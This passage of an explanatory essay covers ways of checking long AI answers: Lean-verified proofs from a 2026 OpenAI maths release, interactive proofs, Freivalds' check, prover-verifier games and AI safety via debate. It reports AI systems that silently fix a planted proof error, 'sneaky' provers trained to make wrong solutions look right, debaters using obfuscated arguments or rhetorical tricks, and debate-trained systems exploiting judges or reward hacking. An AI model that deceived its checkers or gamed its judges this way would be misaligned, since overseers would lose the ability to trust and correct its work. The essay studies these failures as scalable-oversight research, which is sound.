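Far fewer people have examined the mathematics that OpenAI released in October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three of them less than a day later because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code. The withdrawals are weak evidence of how many errors remain, since they reflect only what readers noticed in one day. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

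About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, and had supplied whatever code it had. Buzzard expects most of the code to pass the remaining tests, but in many cases nobody had yet run them.

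Even when the code does prove the main theorem, the written proof may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write a bad proof of a true statement in Lean. The statement was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and the proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model silently corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof. A reader who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

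The same thing can happen in research. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, has both a paper and a Lean version, and Bastounis and colleagues found places where the two differ. In one place, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker lemma by a different argument. To bound one quantity, it needs control of five extra derivatives, while the paper's argument needs four. The researchers don't claim that the paper's lemma is false. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but readers who want to reuse the paper's lemmas still have to check the paper's proofs of them.

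A formal statement can also match the official problem and still disappoint the people who cared about it. The official Navier–Stokes problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses one. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett calls this a controversial loophole. A kernel could not have determined whether the version with a force was the question mathematicians wanted answered.

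### Correctness without understanding

Philosophers were arguing about unread proofs long before Lean. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They showed that if any map needed five colours, the smallest such map would contain at least one of more than a thousand arrangements of regions. Then they used a computer to show that none of these arrangements could occur in that map. The calculation took over a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

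In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changes what a proof is. Mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning that somebody could go through it from beginning to end and see that it worked. Nobody could do that for the computer's part of this proof. People accepted that part because they trusted the machine and its program, and such trust comes from experience. Tymoczko concluded that either the theorem remained unproved or mathematicians had let a kind of experiment into mathematics.

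Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius. Simon proves so many results that other Martians begin to accept new ones on his word alone, and "Simon says" becomes a step in their proofs. An appeal to a computer has the same form, and it can be better only if there is evidence that computers are reliable.

In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge argued that somebody could know the four-colour theorem a priori, which means without using experience as evidence, even if they relied on a computer that might be wrong. Anyone working through a long proof relies on memory for the earlier steps. Burge held that this doesn't turn the proof into an experiment, because memory only preserves the reasoning and the proof contains no premise about how good the mathematician's memory is. He thought relying on other people can work the same way.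 In his view, we are entitled to accept what we understand from an apparently rational source unless we have reason to doubt it. Seeing the words on a page lets us receive the message but isn't part of what justifies believing it. Burge extended this to computers, whose workings reflect the reasoning of the people who designed them.

Burge may be right about what kind of knowledge this is, but his reply gives a judge little practical help. The entitlement lasts only until there is reason for doubt, and the Collatz episode gave one. People then did roughly what Tymoczko's account predicts. They looked for faults, built different checkers and repeated the runs on different machines, as experimenters do. The proof about con-leche lets them rely less on experience, but they still need evidence that the computers running it work.

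The Martians have to trust Simon, but a proof assistant lets people accept Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Claude. They only have to trust a few small programs that anyone can inspect and that have no stake in the result. Similarly, Georges Gonthier proved the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq in 2005, so people no longer had to trust a program written specially for that theorem.

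The debate in 2026 was mostly about what mathematicians lose when they accept a theorem that nobody can explain. Alpöge had a written version of more than 250,000 pages but considered it too unreadable to publish. Maier objects that mathematics consists of explanations as well as true statements, and that no checker can supply the explanations. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the early reactions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called a Lean certificate the strongest check available but expected extracting the proof's ideas to take years. Terence Tao placed the proof at the least digested end of a range that begins with proofs people can read.

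How much it matters that nobody understands a proof depends on what someone wants from the theorem. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a verified formal proof of it would make them secure even if nobody understood why it is true. But someone who wants to extend the proof's method to another problem needs to understand its ideas. Understanding can also reveal that the formal statement is too easy to prove or isn't the one people had in mind, which a proof checker can't detect.

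It is a less reliable guide to whether a proof is correct. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres recounts that another mathematician had been reading the proof for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

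A formal proof may also make a result easier to understand. Taylor uses Lean to create "checkpoints" in long papers, and can take more risks with the remaining parts once the kernel has accepted the earlier ones. Sernau's group could cut the Riemann proof to less than a hundredth of its length without worrying about breaking it, because the kernel would have rejected a broken version. Turning the proof into an explanation takes longer. By 22 November Rubinstein had used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory, but its central inequality still rested on thirteen assumptions that the guide did not prove.

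## Checking a long answer by questions and samples

A computer can check 17 million lines of Lean because every line follows exact rules. Most long answers aren't written that way, and a human judge has time to check only a few parts and must choose which ones. A fixed routine such as the last-digit test is easy to cheat, but nobody can prepare for questions that the judge picks at random once the answer is final.

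### Interactive proofs

The theory of random questioning goes back to the 1980s. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) describe a conversation between a verifier with limited computing time and a prover with unlimited computing power. Both can make random choices. In the first version, from 1985, Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that the recipient of such a proof "must actively ask questions".

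One of their examples uses the remainders of square numbers and works even with small numbers. A square number that isn't a multiple of 7 leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7. Suppose a prover claims that no square leaves a remainder of 3. The verifier squares a random number that isn't a multiple of 7, then secretly tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the verifier sends the prover the square's remainder. If it lands tails, the verifier multiplies the square by 3 first and sends the remainder of the result. Multiplying by 3 turns the remainders 1, 2 and 4 into 3, 6 and 5, so a prover that can recognise the remainders of squares can always tell how the coin landed.

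The same claim about 2 would be false, because 3² is 9, which leaves 2 when divided by 7. Multiplying by 2 turns 1, 2 and 4 into 2, 4 and 1, so the verifier's message looks the same on heads as on tails. The prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. With 7, the verifier could try all the squares instead. With a number hundreds of digits long, there are too many to try, but the questioning works the same way.

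A verifier can also use questions to check some claims that have no known short certificate. For example, a prover might claim that two large networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would make them identical. The verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels, shows the prover the result and asks which network it came from. A prover that can tell the networks apart always answers correctly, but if the networks are the same, the prover has to guess.

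An interactive proof must satisfy two conditions, now called completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if the claim is true and the prover is honest, the verifier almost always accepts. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier almost never accepts, whatever the prover does. In symbols, with |x| for the length of the claim x and k for any fixed number, the conditions for long enough claims are:

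- x true, honest prover: Pr(verifier accepts) ≥ 1 − 1/|x|ᵏ
- x false, any prover: Pr(verifier accepts) ≤ 1/|x|ᵏ

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier only needs to trust that its own coin tosses are random. It doesn't need to trust the prover or know how the prover works.

Later results showed that interactive proofs can establish the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took. One such question is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, where a written proof might have to cover a vast number of possible replies.

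### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a random check that is simple enough to do by hand. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two matrices, you combine each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Take these two, written row by row:

A = [1 2; 3 4]  B = [5 6; 7 8]

The top left entry of AB is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the whole product is [19 22; 43 50]. Suppose a system returns C = [19 22; 43 51], which has one wrong entry.

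To check C without working out AB, the judge picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. Multiplying C by r just adds up the columns of C for which r has a 1. If C is right, the two results always match. There are four possible choices of r here:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
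| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

A false product of any size passes at most half the time. For any wrong entry, one part of r determines whether that entry's column is included. If the rest of r is fixed, switching that part between 0 and 1 changes the mismatch in the entry's row by the size of the error. The mismatch can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two choices exposes the mistake.

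For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while one of Freivalds' checks takes at most three million. Ten checks, each with a newly picked r, accept a false product less than once in a thousand times. But the system must commit to C before the judge picks r. A system that knew the judge would use (1, 0) could pass the check with only the first column of C correct, as in the example here.

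### When the verifier is a person

The theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, but a tired person might add up a column wrongly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for such mistakes. In its main example, an AI model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, picks one at random and asks the model to show that the schedule meets it. If Lee gives a talk from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15, comparing the two entries exposes the conflict.

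Let q be the most often that a false claim can pass a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the least often that the person carries it out correctly. A false claim then fails at least c(1 − q) of the time, so the chance that it passes is at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The reviewer keeps a running score M, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies M by 1/q̄. If a check fails, they reject the claim and stop. They accept the claim once M reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance of false acceptance they will tolerate. For δ = 5%, M must reach 20. If M doesn't reach 1/δ within T rounds, they reject the claim.

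The first theorem says that a false claim reaches the required score with probability at most δ, however the system adapts its answers:

Pr(M ≥ 1/δ at some round up to T) ≤ δ

The score behaves like the money of a gambler who stakes everything on each bet, at odds that are fair or worse. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20 this way.

The second theorem is about true claims. Let a be the least often that an honest system gives an adequate response, and let K be the number of rounds that an error-free review needs, which must fit within T. Then

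Pr(a true claim is accepted) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K

Neither theorem requires the rounds to be independent, but a and c must hold at every point in the review. This is demanding for c, because a system might give accurate answers in a form that raises the person's chance of making a mistake. An average success rate across many reviewers wouldn't show that c holds at every point.

### How many checks to make

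The trade-off is easiest to see if the rounds are independent and the system always responds adequately. If each check passes a false claim at most half the time, seven checks carried out perfectly bring false acceptance below 1%, since (1/2)⁷ is 1/128. Every extra check also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake:

| How often the person carries out a check correctly | False claims that pass all seven (at most) | True claims that pass all seven (at least) |
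|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.78% | 100% |
| 99% | 0.84% | 93% |
| 95% | 1.10% | 70% |

At 95%, false acceptance is again slightly above 1%. An eighth check would bring it below 1%, but then only about 66% of true claims would be accepted.

One remedy is to redo a failed check, with the same random choice, before rejecting the claim. If mistakes on the two attempts are independent, a person who is right 95% of the time and makes eight checks this way will accept about 98% of true claims and less than 1% of false ones. But someone who misread an entry the first time may misread it again, so it would be better for a second person to redo the check.

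Zhang and colleagues also ask when several small checks are better than one big one. They compare checking the product of two 20-by-20 matrices by multiplying them directly with making five of Freivalds' checks for the same total effort. Direct multiplication lets through a false product up to 6.2% of the time, because the person may slip in the long calculation, while the five checks let one through at most 3.3% of the time. These figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is, and halving the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication lowers its error rate to 3.4%. Nobody has yet tested whether people carry out the proposed checks reliably.

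Even if checks rarely accept a wrong answer, most accepted answers can still be wrong when right answers are rare, as in medical screening. If a system solves only one in two hundred of the problems it attempts, an answer that passes seven checks at 99% reliability may have only about a 36% chance of being right.

The guarantees apply only to checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, and for ordinary questioning that chance is unknown. Zhang and colleagues simulated exchanges in which one AI model defended an answer and another questioned it freely. On graduate-level science questions, the older model Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones, a Bayes factor of about 4.5. On a harder set of exam questions, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right.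 *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of the same kind of exchange, warns that an AI verifier may reject good arguments or miss bad ones when a question is near the limit of its ability.

### When random samples fail

Random checks work poorly when a fault shows in only one place. Suppose a schedule has to meet 40 requirements and breaks one of them. Each random check has a 39 in 40 chance of missing the fault. If the same requirement can be picked more than once, it takes 119 checks to have a 95% chance of finding the fault, since (39/40)¹¹⁹ is just under 5%. Checking all 40 requirements once would take about a third as many checks and be certain to find it.

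Never drawing the same requirement twice helps, but the organiser would still need 38 draws for a 95% chance of finding a single broken requirement among the 40. Sampling saves more work when faults are common. If the schedule broke eight of the 40 requirements, 14 draws would be enough, even with repeats allowed.

Mistakes by the reviewer make long reviews even worse. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a schedule has 100 requirements, the reviewer carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, and the tolerated chance of false acceptance is 5%. The schedule would have to pass 332 random checks in a row, which even a perfect schedule would have practically no chance of doing. If the reviewer draws a random requirement only one round in five, and otherwise asks about whatever looks suspicious, the number rises to 1,663. The questions based on suspicion don't count towards acceptance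 because they have no guaranteed chance of finding a conflict, though they may well be the quickest way to find one.

### Making one fault show in many places

Freivalds' check can find a single wrong entry in a matrix product because each of its questions tests many entries together. Each question adds up about half the columns, so one wrong entry affects at least half of all the possible questions. In a product with a million entries, checking one entry at random would find that mistake only once in a million tries on average.

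The same idea works for any list of numbers. The lists 2, 5, 7 and 2, 5, 8 differ in one place out of three. Used as coefficients, they give the formulas 2 + 5x + 7x² and 2 + 5x + 8x², which differ by x² and so disagree for every x except 0. Formulas made this way from two different lists of 40 numbers agree for at most 39 values of x. If you write out the value of each formula for 1,000 different values of x, the two tables will disagree in at least 961 places, so comparing them at one random place will reveal the difference at least 96% of the time.

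Probabilistically checkable proofs use redundancy like this to spread any fault in a proof across the whole text. The prover rewrites the proof in a longer format, and the verifier reads a few symbols at random places and tests whether they are consistent. If the claim is false, anything the prover writes will fail a good share of these tests. Some tests check that the text is in the redundant format, since a dishonest prover could write anything. Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that every claim in NP has a proof of this kind, and that the number of symbols the verifier needs to read doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

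A mathematician could therefore become highly confident in a theorem after reading only a few symbols, as Thaler (2023) points out in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*. For a long time this was true only in principle, because simple versions of the methods would have taken the prover trillions of years, even on very short computations. The methods are now efficient enough for some uses in cryptography, though the prover still has to do a fair amount of computation.

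These methods require a claim with an exact mathematical form. Nobody knows how to rewrite a diagnosis or a legal argument so that any flaw would show up almost everywhere. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes this as the main obstacle to using interactive proofs to oversee AI. The classical results assume a fully specified computation, while many tasks given to AI depend at some points on human judgement. Debate, in which two systems argue about an answer before a weaker judge, can handle such tasks, but its guarantees assume that one system is truthful.

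One way to avoid that assumption is to save a copy of the AI model's state. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), the verifier can return the prover to an earlier point in the conversation and ask a different question. The prover then answers with no memory of the first question, which isn't possible with a human witness. These protocols still assume that the human judgements they rely on are correct, so they don't protect against errors in those judgements.

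### Breaking a question into parts

When an answer has no exact form, people can try splitting the question into smaller ones. In 2018 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, a way of training an AI system on questions too hard for a person to answer. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, asks the system to answer those and combines the results. For instance, whether a drug is safe for a patient depends partly on whether it interacts with their other drugs and whether their kidneys can clear it. The developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly. The improved system can answer harder sub-questions, so the person can take on harder questions, and the process repeats.

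This depends on the person asking the right sub-questions. If they don't ask about the kidneys, the combined answer may be wrong even though every part is right. The next version of the system would then learn the mistake and repeat it in later answers.

Factored evaluation uses the same idea to judge an argument. Each judge sees only one step, so nobody has to understand the whole argument. Zhang and colleagues describe 2020 experiments by William Saunders and colleagues in which judges working this way caught some invalid arguments. But the judges' verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

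This may be partly because judges' errors add up over many steps. If judges wrongly reject 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, a sound argument of twenty steps passes only about 36% of the time. Accepting arguments despite a few rejected steps would help, but it would also let through arguments with a single fatal flaw. Other flaws lie in how the steps fit together. For example, one step might be that a patient's kidneys were healthy in 2019, and another that the drug is safe for people with healthy kidneys. Both may be true, but a judge who sees only one of them has no reason to ask whether the patient's kidneys are still healthy.

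### Training systems to give checkable answers

Developers can also train a system to give answers that are easier to check, since training only for correct answers can make its reasoning harder to follow. In some puzzle games, for example, GPT-6 Astra plans its moves in its own algebraic shorthand.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained two OpenAI models against each other on school maths problems. The smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was right. The larger model, the prover, earned rewards for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be right, which had to be correct when it played the "helpful" role and wrong when it played the "sneaky" one. The researchers then trained a new verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far, and repeated the process.

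The researchers also tested whether the method helped people, giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only to be correct made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately. With the new method, the helpful solutions became easier to judge over successive rounds. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the original model's solutions and were correct much more often. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to recognize as wrong, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

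The contractors could probably have solved these problems themselves with more time, so the experiment provides little evidence about answers beyond the judge's ability. The training also requires problems with known answers, and it worked poorly when the verifier was as large as the prover or 10,000 times smaller.

The method also made the system less accurate, an effect that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. According to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

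Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by splitting the job between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solution in a form that a weak verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their test with small models, the solver alone got 57.0% of the problems right, the solver with the translator got 56.9%, and a version of the original method got 22.3%. The original method may have scored lower partly because their version gave the model no chance to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. The translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, about 43% of the total in this test, so the verifier still has to catch them.

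Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no measurable loss of accuracy with a different method. During training, a stronger and a weaker model wrote each solution together, and a coin toss decided which model wrote each word. The stronger model learned to reason in a way the weaker one could continue. Working alone on competition maths problems, it did about as well as a model trained without a partner. When the weaker model took over every other step of the reasoning, the pair kept 99.8% of the stronger model's score, compared with 94.3% after ordinary training.

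*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) also counts reasoning as more legible if a weaker model can pick it up halfway and finish it. But continuing an argument is different from checking it. Jiao and colleagues caution that the weaker model may succeed without understanding what the stronger model wrote, for instance by working out part of the answer itself. They also measured how well the weaker model could predict the stronger model's next words, but a wrong argument can be as easy to predict as a right one.

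## Having a second system challenge the answer

A judge who checks random parts of a long answer can easily miss its only flaw. It may be better to have a second AI system look for the flaw, so that the judge only has to confirm it. But the second system might also miss the flaw, choose not to report it, or object to something sound. Debate is meant to prevent these failures by having two systems compete to convince the judge.

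### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave more true and useful information, and only the winner earns a reward. Both systems may give the same answer, so the rules never force either to defend a falsehood.

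Suppose the judge asks two systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until Alice says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has no answer to Bob's case against Alaska.

A full comparison of holidays would cover beaches, prices, weather and much else, but the debate follows a single line of argument, and the judge has to settle only the point where it ends. If both systems choose their replies well, the decision on that point is good evidence about the whole comparison. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They think the claim needs testing and expect the result to vary with the setting.

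"AI Safety via Debate" reports a test on pictures of handwritten digits. A simple classifier that saw six random pixels of a digit named it correctly 59.4% of the time. Two programs that could see the whole picture then took turns revealing pixels to the classifier, three each, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won for 88.9% of the pictures, even though a picture counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the dishonest program didn't have to name a digit in advance, the figure fell to 74.4%. Neither program could misreport a pixel, so the honest program had an easier task than it would in an argument made in words.

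### What perfect debaters could settle

With one system and a judge H, the judge can accept an answer to a question q if some statement x is convincing. A rival who can reply makes the test harder, because x must now survive every possible reply y. More turns add more layers:

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H accepts (q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Irving and colleagues point out that debates of this form can settle any question in PSPACE if the judge is a fast computer program and the debaters play perfectly. Interactive proofs can settle the same class of questions.

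Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25, and Bob challenges her. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and if her figures add up to 26, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half she has miscounted, Alice splits it again, and after about seven rounds they are arguing about one number. If Alice says that 91 is prime, the judge can divide it by 7 and see that she is wrong. About 330 rounds would be enough to settle a dispute over the number of primes with up to a hundred digits, although nobody could ever list them all.

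Bob can pick out the half with the wrong count only if he knows how many primes it contains. In the theorem he knows this because both debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power. The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on the final step. Real debaters and judges meet neither condition.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

In 2020, researchers had people debate physics problems in front of human judges. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes several tricks that dishonest debaters used and the rules that stopped them. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and decide later what it had meant. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved earlier, which wouldn't know how the debate had gone since. The debater would then have to settle on one meaning or risk contradicting its copy.

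One trick, the obfuscated argument, survived every change to the rules. Both debaters know that the argument's conclusion is wrong, but neither can tell which step is at fault. For example, nobody is known to have factored RSA-2048, a large challenge number, but a quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which would be able to factor the number. If the debaters keep dividing the ranges without knowing where the factors are, the judge will almost certainly end up looking at a range that contains none.

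Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The physics arguments were harder to spot. To build one, a debater assumes a plausible claim that supports the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true, then repeats the process. Eventually the debater has assumed enough falsehoods to defend almost anything, and the other debater can't identify them.

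Honest arguments can also be long and fragile, and a dishonest debater can claim that they too must contain a mistake somewhere. In one honest argument, partly written out in about 30 steps, the debaters' largest disagreement on the points they had reached was roughly 100% versus 96%. Few judges can reliably tell these two probabilities apart, but if 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is only 29%.

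Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust only arguments that were short enough for the debaters to search thoroughly or that would still hold despite several mistakes. They think many important decisions rest on neither kind of argument. An expert may be confident because they have seen thousands of similar cases, and may be unable to turn that confidence into steps a layperson can check.

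### Two replies

One remedy is to have the first debater write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. The second debater points to a faulty step, and the judge looks only at that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The scheme also allows steps that depend on human judgement.

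In one example, a system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in that study's methods. If the second system disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the first system wins if about 75% of them find such a flaw.

The argument must not be too sensitive to such judgements. Its sensitivity is measured by a number K. If the probabilities of individual judgements shift by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² and doesn't depend on the argument's length. The protocol as printed still requires millions of judgements of the disputed step even when K is 1, though proofs of this kind often use much larger numbers than a practical version would need.

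The more serious limitation is that someone has to write out the argument in a form a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version may be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short, branching form but changes the second debater's task. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the first debater, the prover, breaks its claim into a few smaller ones. The second, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true and how they depend on one another. The prover then has to choose a smaller claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The next round is about that claim, and a person judges the final round.

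Suppose a number is the product of two large secret primes, and the prover claims it is prime. The prover splits the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Neither debater can tell which range contains one. The estimator replies that exactly one of the ten claims is false, so each claim has a 90% chance of being true, but the conclusion is certainly wrong. If a person could settle one range immediately, a prover that picked a range at random and called 90% too low would gain 0.1 points nine times in ten and lose 0.9 points one time in ten, for an average gain of zero.

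Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can resist any dishonest prover this way, using a limited multiple of the prover's computing power. But an estimator can also defeat honest arguments by calling every step slightly doubtful, so an honest prover needs a stable argument. If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then for some modest number ρ:

Pr(the conclusion drawn from them is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

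For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the errors are correlated, so ρ is 4. An argument with a thousand steps that fails if any one step fails has a ρ of 1,000.

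Unstable arguments lose whether or not they are true, so requiring stability can cause false rejections but not false acceptances. The honest prover must also be able to answer all the smaller questions. Each round can contain only a few of them, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number. The guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks with each level. With a ρ of 4 and ten levels below the original claim, it is about one four-millionth of a point, which would be hard to detect in training. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem, which originally defined stability incorrectly.

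### Which baseline to compare with

Early debate experiments mostly used reading comprehension questions about a passage that only the debaters could see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, found that debate helped judges more than hearing from one expert. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong AI models also helped weaker judges in this setting. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues included tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could, and on these debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Debate may have helped in the earlier experiments mainly because the debaters could quote the passage.

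Hearing from one expert, with no opponent, is called consultancy. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters tell the system which answer to defend, and half the time that answer is wrong. In open consultancy, the system argues for the answer it has chosen.

The choice between assigned and open consultancy can reverse the result of an experiment. Suppose a system knows the right answer 90% of the time. A judge who always believes it will be right 50% of the time in assigned consultancy, where the system has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and 90% of the time in open consultancy, where it chooses which answer to defend. If judges are right 80% of the time after a debate, debate will look 30 points better than assigned consultancy and 10 points worse than open consultancy. Open consultancy is the fairer comparison because people who consult an AI system normally hear the answer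 it has chosen. Assigned consultancy is still useful for measuring how well judges resist a system that argues skilfully for something false.

### Debates in front of people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested debate on non-experts, with no hidden passage for them to learn about. It analysed 507 human judgements about ten subjects, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or paid for exploratory research into them and then lost interest.

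In the main condition, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers assigned each copy one of the statements and gave it three turns of up to 100 words. The share of participants who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant increase. In assigned consultancy, where other participants could question a single system, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

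This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, while the other groups began near it, so about half of the debate group's improvement could have come from people giving up a wrong answer and guessing. It also finished only nine points above the consultancy group. When participants were asked after the debate about a question related to the one debated, 58.4% were right, which was not significantly better than chance.

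Combining several judges' answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted the judges' votes by confidence, the share of groups that were right rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting groups discuss the debate before giving their final answers did not improve the result further.

Debate was less useful to AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think the larger models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from debate. However, a judge that already knows the answer can still be persuaded to change it. The study used simple factual questions, so it is weak evidence about long chains of reasoning.

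Judges may also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read an AI debate about who was guilty in one of four detective stories. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, fallacies or sheer length. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical trick may have a smaller effect.

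Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not be the cause, because each story always had the same order and two of the stories may have been harder. Judges who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

Liu and colleagues told the debaters to use these tricks, but debaters rewarded for winning during training could also learn some on their own. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments that trained systems through debate. In one, the systems became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, systems trained through debate did less reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly) than systems trained in the ordinary way on an AI judge's verdicts.

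### One critique instead of a debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming or logic problem. The same model in a separate role, the critic, then decided whether to agree with the solution, and the two argued for two rounds. A weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was right, and the researchers could check its verdict automatically.

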